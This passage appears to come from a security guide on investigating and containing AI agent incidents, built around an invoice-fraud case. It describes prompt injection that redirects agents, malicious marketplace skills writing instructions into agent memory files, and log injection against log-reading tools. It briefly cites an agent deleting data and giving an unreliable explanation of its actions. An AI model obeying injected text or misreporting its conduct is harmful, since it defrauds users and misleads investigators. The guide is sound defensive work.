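| The agent, on Dana's instruction | A matching call that her request explains | Close the alert, or change the policy if she shouldn't be able to ask for this |
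| The agent, on someone else's instruction | A matching call that her request doesn't explain | Hold the agent and look for the text that misled it |
| An outsider using the agent's identity | No matching call, and the token came from an unfamiliar program or network | Revoke the token, because pausing the agent won't stop the outsider |

Sometimes nobody instructed the agent to do what it did. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a vendor article, points out that agent incidents frequently have no attacker, and that classifying an incident takes longer than stopping it. An agent's own mistake looks like the case in the third row of the table until investigators search for a misleading text and find none.

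An outsider can also impersonate the user and give the agent instructions. Microsoft describes phishing attacks that take over a developer's GitHub account and then misuse GitHub's coding agent. The agent's log would show a request from the developer's account and a tool call that fits the request, so the analyst should check the developer's recent sign-ins before accepting the request as genuine.

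### What changed the session's course

Some evidence disappears quickly. The *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems* lists what to save in the first minutes, including the trace and session identifiers, the account each tool used, any approval, and the version of the policy in force. The list also includes the memory records the agent read or changed, the network destinations it was allowed to contact, and those it did contact.

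The analyst can then work backwards from the harmful call to the last call that Dana's request explains. The best place to start looking for the cause is the text that entered the model's context just before the first call the request doesn't explain. If that text looks harmless, the cause may be something the agent read earlier, such as a tool description, a saved memory or a message from another agent.

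An analyst who finds the text should then search for other copies, because the same email may be in 40 mailboxes and other agents may have read it. If the analyst can't find the text, every source in the session remains suspect, and the agent should resume only with fewer tools or more approvals.

### What the agent reached

To identify the affected systems, investigators start with every call made after the agent's behaviour changed in the session. They include refused calls, which can reveal what the attacker wanted. Each agent that received a message from the session needs the same search, and investigators can find these agents through the delegation chain described earlier. Any password or token that appeared in the session counts as exposed.

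A corrupted connector may have misled other agents too, so the investigation has to cover them. For a malicious package, OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) advises finding every installed version and working out which teams use it. At Dana's company, every supplier check since the connector's latest update is suspect, including those in sessions that raised no alert.

### Choosing how to contain it

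| Action | What it stops | What it may leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Its next calls | Stolen tokens that still work, and tasks it has handed to other agents | All its work stops |
| Revoke its tokens | New use of those credentials by the agent or a thief | Access tokens that some services accept until they expire | Anything sharing the account stops too |
| Detach a connector | New calls to that connector | False data and instructions already in other sessions | Every agent that needs it loses it |
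| Block one tool, or require approval for it | One kind of action | The agent's other tools | Usually small, apart from extra prompts |
| Isolate the machine | Network access for a local agent and the programs it started | Agents and jobs in cloud services | The user can't work normally either |

*AI Incident Response*, by Zenity, a company that sells agent security, describes containment as a decision about scope. It argues that controls on a single session are often enough, but that shared credentials, connectors, persistent memory and queued actions need wider containment.

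In the fraud at Dana's company, the analyst should pause the invoice agent, cancel the pending payment and detach the supplier connector from every agent. Isolating Dana's laptop would achieve little, because the damage happened in the mail and payment systems. Revoking her mail token would cause little disruption, because she can grant a new one in a minute. Replacing the credential for the connector's service account could interrupt other agents for an hour, but the company has to do it because the corrupted connector held that credential.

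Sources disagree about whether to pause an agent or revoke its credentials first. NHIMG, which offers training on identities for software, puts pausing the agent's orchestration before disabling its identity and ending its tokens, while AI Investigations puts revoking credentials before suspending anything. Pausing first seems better for a hijacked agent that the company controls, since an agent that loses one means of access may try another. Revoking first is better when somebody has stolen the token or the company can't reach the machine.

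Somebody also needs the authority to shut the agent down. OWASP's guide gives the decision about a kill switch to a model governance lead. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, while an engineer carries it out. Either arrangement works if the person who decides can be reached at night. OWASP also advises checking, before switching the model off, whether critical business processes depend on it. This is much easier if the inventory already lists those dependencies.

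### Responding with Defender and Entra

In Scalzi's setup, Defender may have blocked the suspicious call before an analyst sees the case. Microsoft says that on a user's machine, block mode also notifies the user in the agent's window and through Windows. This can help the analyst, because the user may be able to say straight away what they had asked the agent to do.

Blocking a tool call leaves the text that prompted it in the model's context, so the model may try another tool if the session continues. A confirmed injection is therefore a good reason to end the session and restart the task without the malicious source.

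Scalzi notes that each managed agent has an Entra identity with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score. The analyst can use it to find the person responsible and see where the agent signed in. However, Datadog Security Labs reported in July 2026 that Microsoft's documentation described all its risk detections for agents as offline. Unless that has changed, a low risk score is little evidence that an agent is safe.

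An administrator can disable an agent or its blueprint in the Entra admin centre. Disabling is a better first step than deleting because it's easier to reverse. Deleting either one also required a call to Microsoft's programming interface when Datadog wrote. The company can't replace the credentials of a blueprint that an outside publisher controls. It has to disable the agent in its own directory, remove the agent's permissions and ask the publisher to replace the credentials.

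If a user's account is compromised, the analyst can follow it to suspicious agent activity, then revoke the user's session and force a password reset from the same incident, according to D365Hub's *Agent 365*.

### What remains after the agent stops

Pausing Dana's invoice agent wouldn't recall the message it sent to the payments agent, which has its own session and credential. The transfer may already be in the payment system's queue for Friday. The changed payee would also remain on file and be used for the next legitimate payment to Harlow Paper.

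An agent's memory can carry an attack into later sessions. In January 2026, attackers began uploading large numbers of malicious skills to ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. A skill is a packaged workflow that an agent can follow, often with scripts. OWASP (2026) reports that the campaign reached 1,184 skills and that some wrote malicious instructions into the agent's `MEMORY.md` and `SOUL.md` files. Deleting the skill would leave those instructions in place, and the agent would read them in its next session.

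Before returning an agent to service, the analyst should check at least:

- tasks it delegated, and payments or messages still in a queue
- scheduled jobs, startup items and open tunnels
- memory files, standing instructions and connector settings
- new accounts, tokens, mail-forwarding rules and approved commands

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends resetting an agent's compromised memory and purging its conversation history. The analyst should copy both first, because they are evidence. Restoring a memory snapshot from before the incident is usually safer than deleting one suspicious line, since the agent may have saved the same instruction elsewhere in different words.

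### Evidence that can mislead

Because results vary between reruns, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping the model's raw output, along with the prompts and settings. If a malicious document succeeds in 30% of runs, a single rerun will look harmless 70% of the time. Ten reruns would all look harmless only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), assuming the runs are independent and use the same model, tools and data.

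An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, as the Replit deletion showed. AI Investigations advises against asking for one in the first hours, because the answer can contaminate the record and the responder's memory. Asking also restarts the session, and an agent that still has tools might use them. An analyst who wants an explanation can later question a copy of the agent that has no tools, and treat the answer as a lead to check.

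By the time an analyst retrieves a tool definition from the connector, the publisher may already have replaced the malicious wording. The stored fingerprint would show that the definition had changed, but the analyst could not recover the old text from it. The company should therefore save the full text of each version once, filed under its fingerprint.

AI tools that help analysts read logs are exposed to any text an attacker has written into those logs. In February 2026, OpenClaw fixed a flaw that let attackers write text into its logs, which the agent read when troubleshooting. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests running log-reading tools in isolated environments.

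### Elastic's investigation of a Mac

The tunnel that Elastic found on a developer's Mac, described earlier, shows how hard it can be to judge intent. Two searches led to the same computer on July 23, 2026. One started from a domain with a bad reputation on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts on files and websites. The other started from several alerts, including one about an AI tool installing a startup item.

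Elastic's analysts then looked at the preceding days. On July 20, Elastic's software had flagged VPN and tunnel programs as malicious. On July 21, a script contacted an analytics service, and a general-purpose utility wrote to Claude Code's project memory. Alerts about agents starting other programs rose sharply on July 22. The logins, tunnels and startup items followed the next day.

| Evidence | Suspicious reading | Harmless reading |
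|---|---|---|
| Malware alerts on VPN programs | An intruder was preparing a way in | Commercial VPN software often causes such alerts |
| A script contacting an analytics service | Somebody was stealing data | Its requests appeared to retrieve data, not send it out |
| A loop that waited for a website, then logged in | Malware was checking in with its operator | A developer was testing their own application |
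| Status messages in Cyrillic script | The attacker was foreign | The developer may simply use that language |
| Searches for running processes | An intruder was looking for security software | The session was checking that its own services were up |
| Startup items for a server, tunnels and a watchdog | Somebody wanted lasting access | Somebody wanted a dashboard to stay online |

Elastic gave more weight to the sequence of logins, tunnels and startup items than to any single domain's reputation. The sequence looks a lot like someone running a dashboard remotely with an agent's help, but it doesn't show whether that person was the developer. Elastic recommends recording both readings when the evidence supports both.

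A command that printed Claude Code's own login token from the Mac's password store looked alarming but did have a clear explanation, since Claude Code is documented to do this. An analyst who didn't know that could easily have taken the command as proof of theft.

Elastic worked from endpoint records and doesn't report reading the developer's request to Claude Code or speaking to the developer. The company's own SOC could try both, and either might settle the question within an hour. It should also read the memory file, because the change on July 21 could have been the agent's ordinary note-taking or an instruction that affected later sessions.

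The SOC doesn't need to know who was responsible before it responds, because either way a password had appeared in plain text in a command and the tunnels could expose a local application to the internet. The SOC should copy the evidence, replace the password, and remove the startup items before closing the tunnels, because those items could start the tunnels again. Closing Claude Code alone would have left the tunnels running and the startup items in place.

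### What the published guidance covers

OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI both adapt the standard incident-response cycle to AI. OWASP recommends quarantining suspicious sessions and replacing keys that were in use during the exposure. If an outside model provider is the source of the problem, it advises cutting the connection and replacing the associated secrets. The Coalition for Secure AI matches containment to the system's design. It suggests quarantining the source when a system retrieves poisoned documents, and disabling tools and tightening permissions for an agent.

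Much of both guides concerns poisoned training data and altered models, which a company that rents its model usually can't inspect. The Coalition for Secure AI supplies six sample playbooks, including ones for prompt injection and poisoned memory, but none for a malicious connector or privilege escalation between agents. A company should write those two itself and rehearse them. The Coalition suggests quarterly discussion exercises and a review within one or two weeks of resolving an incident.

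Companies may soon have a common way to share what they learn from incidents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, has proposed a reporting framework called SAFE. Participants would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* adds that the framework would include near misses. SAFE was a draft open for comment in August and doesn't replace legal reporting duties, which vary by country and industry.

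### When to block automatically

Automated responses can be much faster than human ones. Microsoft says that in one attack, Defender finished isolating a computer 128 seconds after the first high-severity alert, before the attacker could establish lasting access. But an agent that makes one tool call every five seconds would make 25 calls in that time, so actions that nobody can undo have to be checked before the call.

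Whether to block depends on four quantities: the chance that a flagged call is an attack (*p*), the loss if it succeeds (*L*), the cost of stopping a legitimate call (*C*), and the chance that a person who gets an alert would prevent the loss in time (*s*). Blocking is better than alerting when:

```
p(1 − s)L > (1 − p)C
```

If a £4,820 payment to an unfamiliar account would leave immediately, *s* is zero. Assuming that wrongly stopping a genuine payment costs £50, blocking is worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 1%. In the previous section's example, the classifier alone had a precision of 0.13%, which is too low to justify blocking. Combining it with the new-account check raised precision to about 11%, well above the threshold.

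If the payment isn't sent until Friday, and analysts would stop 95% of fraudulent payments before then, the same block would prevent an average loss of about £27 per flagged payment but cost about £45, so an alert would be better. Holding the payment for approval can be better still, because it reduces *C* to the cost of a short delay.

Some actions are so rarely legitimate that blocking them is easy to justify. In a separate case described by Elastic, endpoint controls blocked a Cursor session that tried to extract decrypted passwords and connector tokens from a Mac. But a first contact between two agents usually warrants only an alert.

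Disabling an identity or isolating a machine needs more caution than refusing a single tool call. SiliconANGLE's *Portnox adds Microsoft Defender integration to police AI agent access* (2026) describes an access-control product that can cut a connection or withdraw an identity's access after a report from Defender, CrowdStrike or SentinelOne. A false alarm from one of these products could therefore stop an agent's work across the company.

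Attackers could also trigger these responses deliberately. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, that under certain conditions an attacker could use Defender's automatic isolation to disable all user accounts. An attacker could similarly disrupt a company's invoice agent by sending hundreds of invoices containing obvious injections, if each one caused the company to pause the agent.

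Automatic responses should therefore start with the single call or session, which is easy to restore. A person should normally approve any response that affects a shared account or several agents, unless irreversible damage is already under way. The company can cap how many agents its software may pause in an hour and have the software call the on-duty analyst when it reaches the cap. High-risk calls should still wait for approval once the cap is reached, or an attacker could use it up with decoys before making the payment they want.
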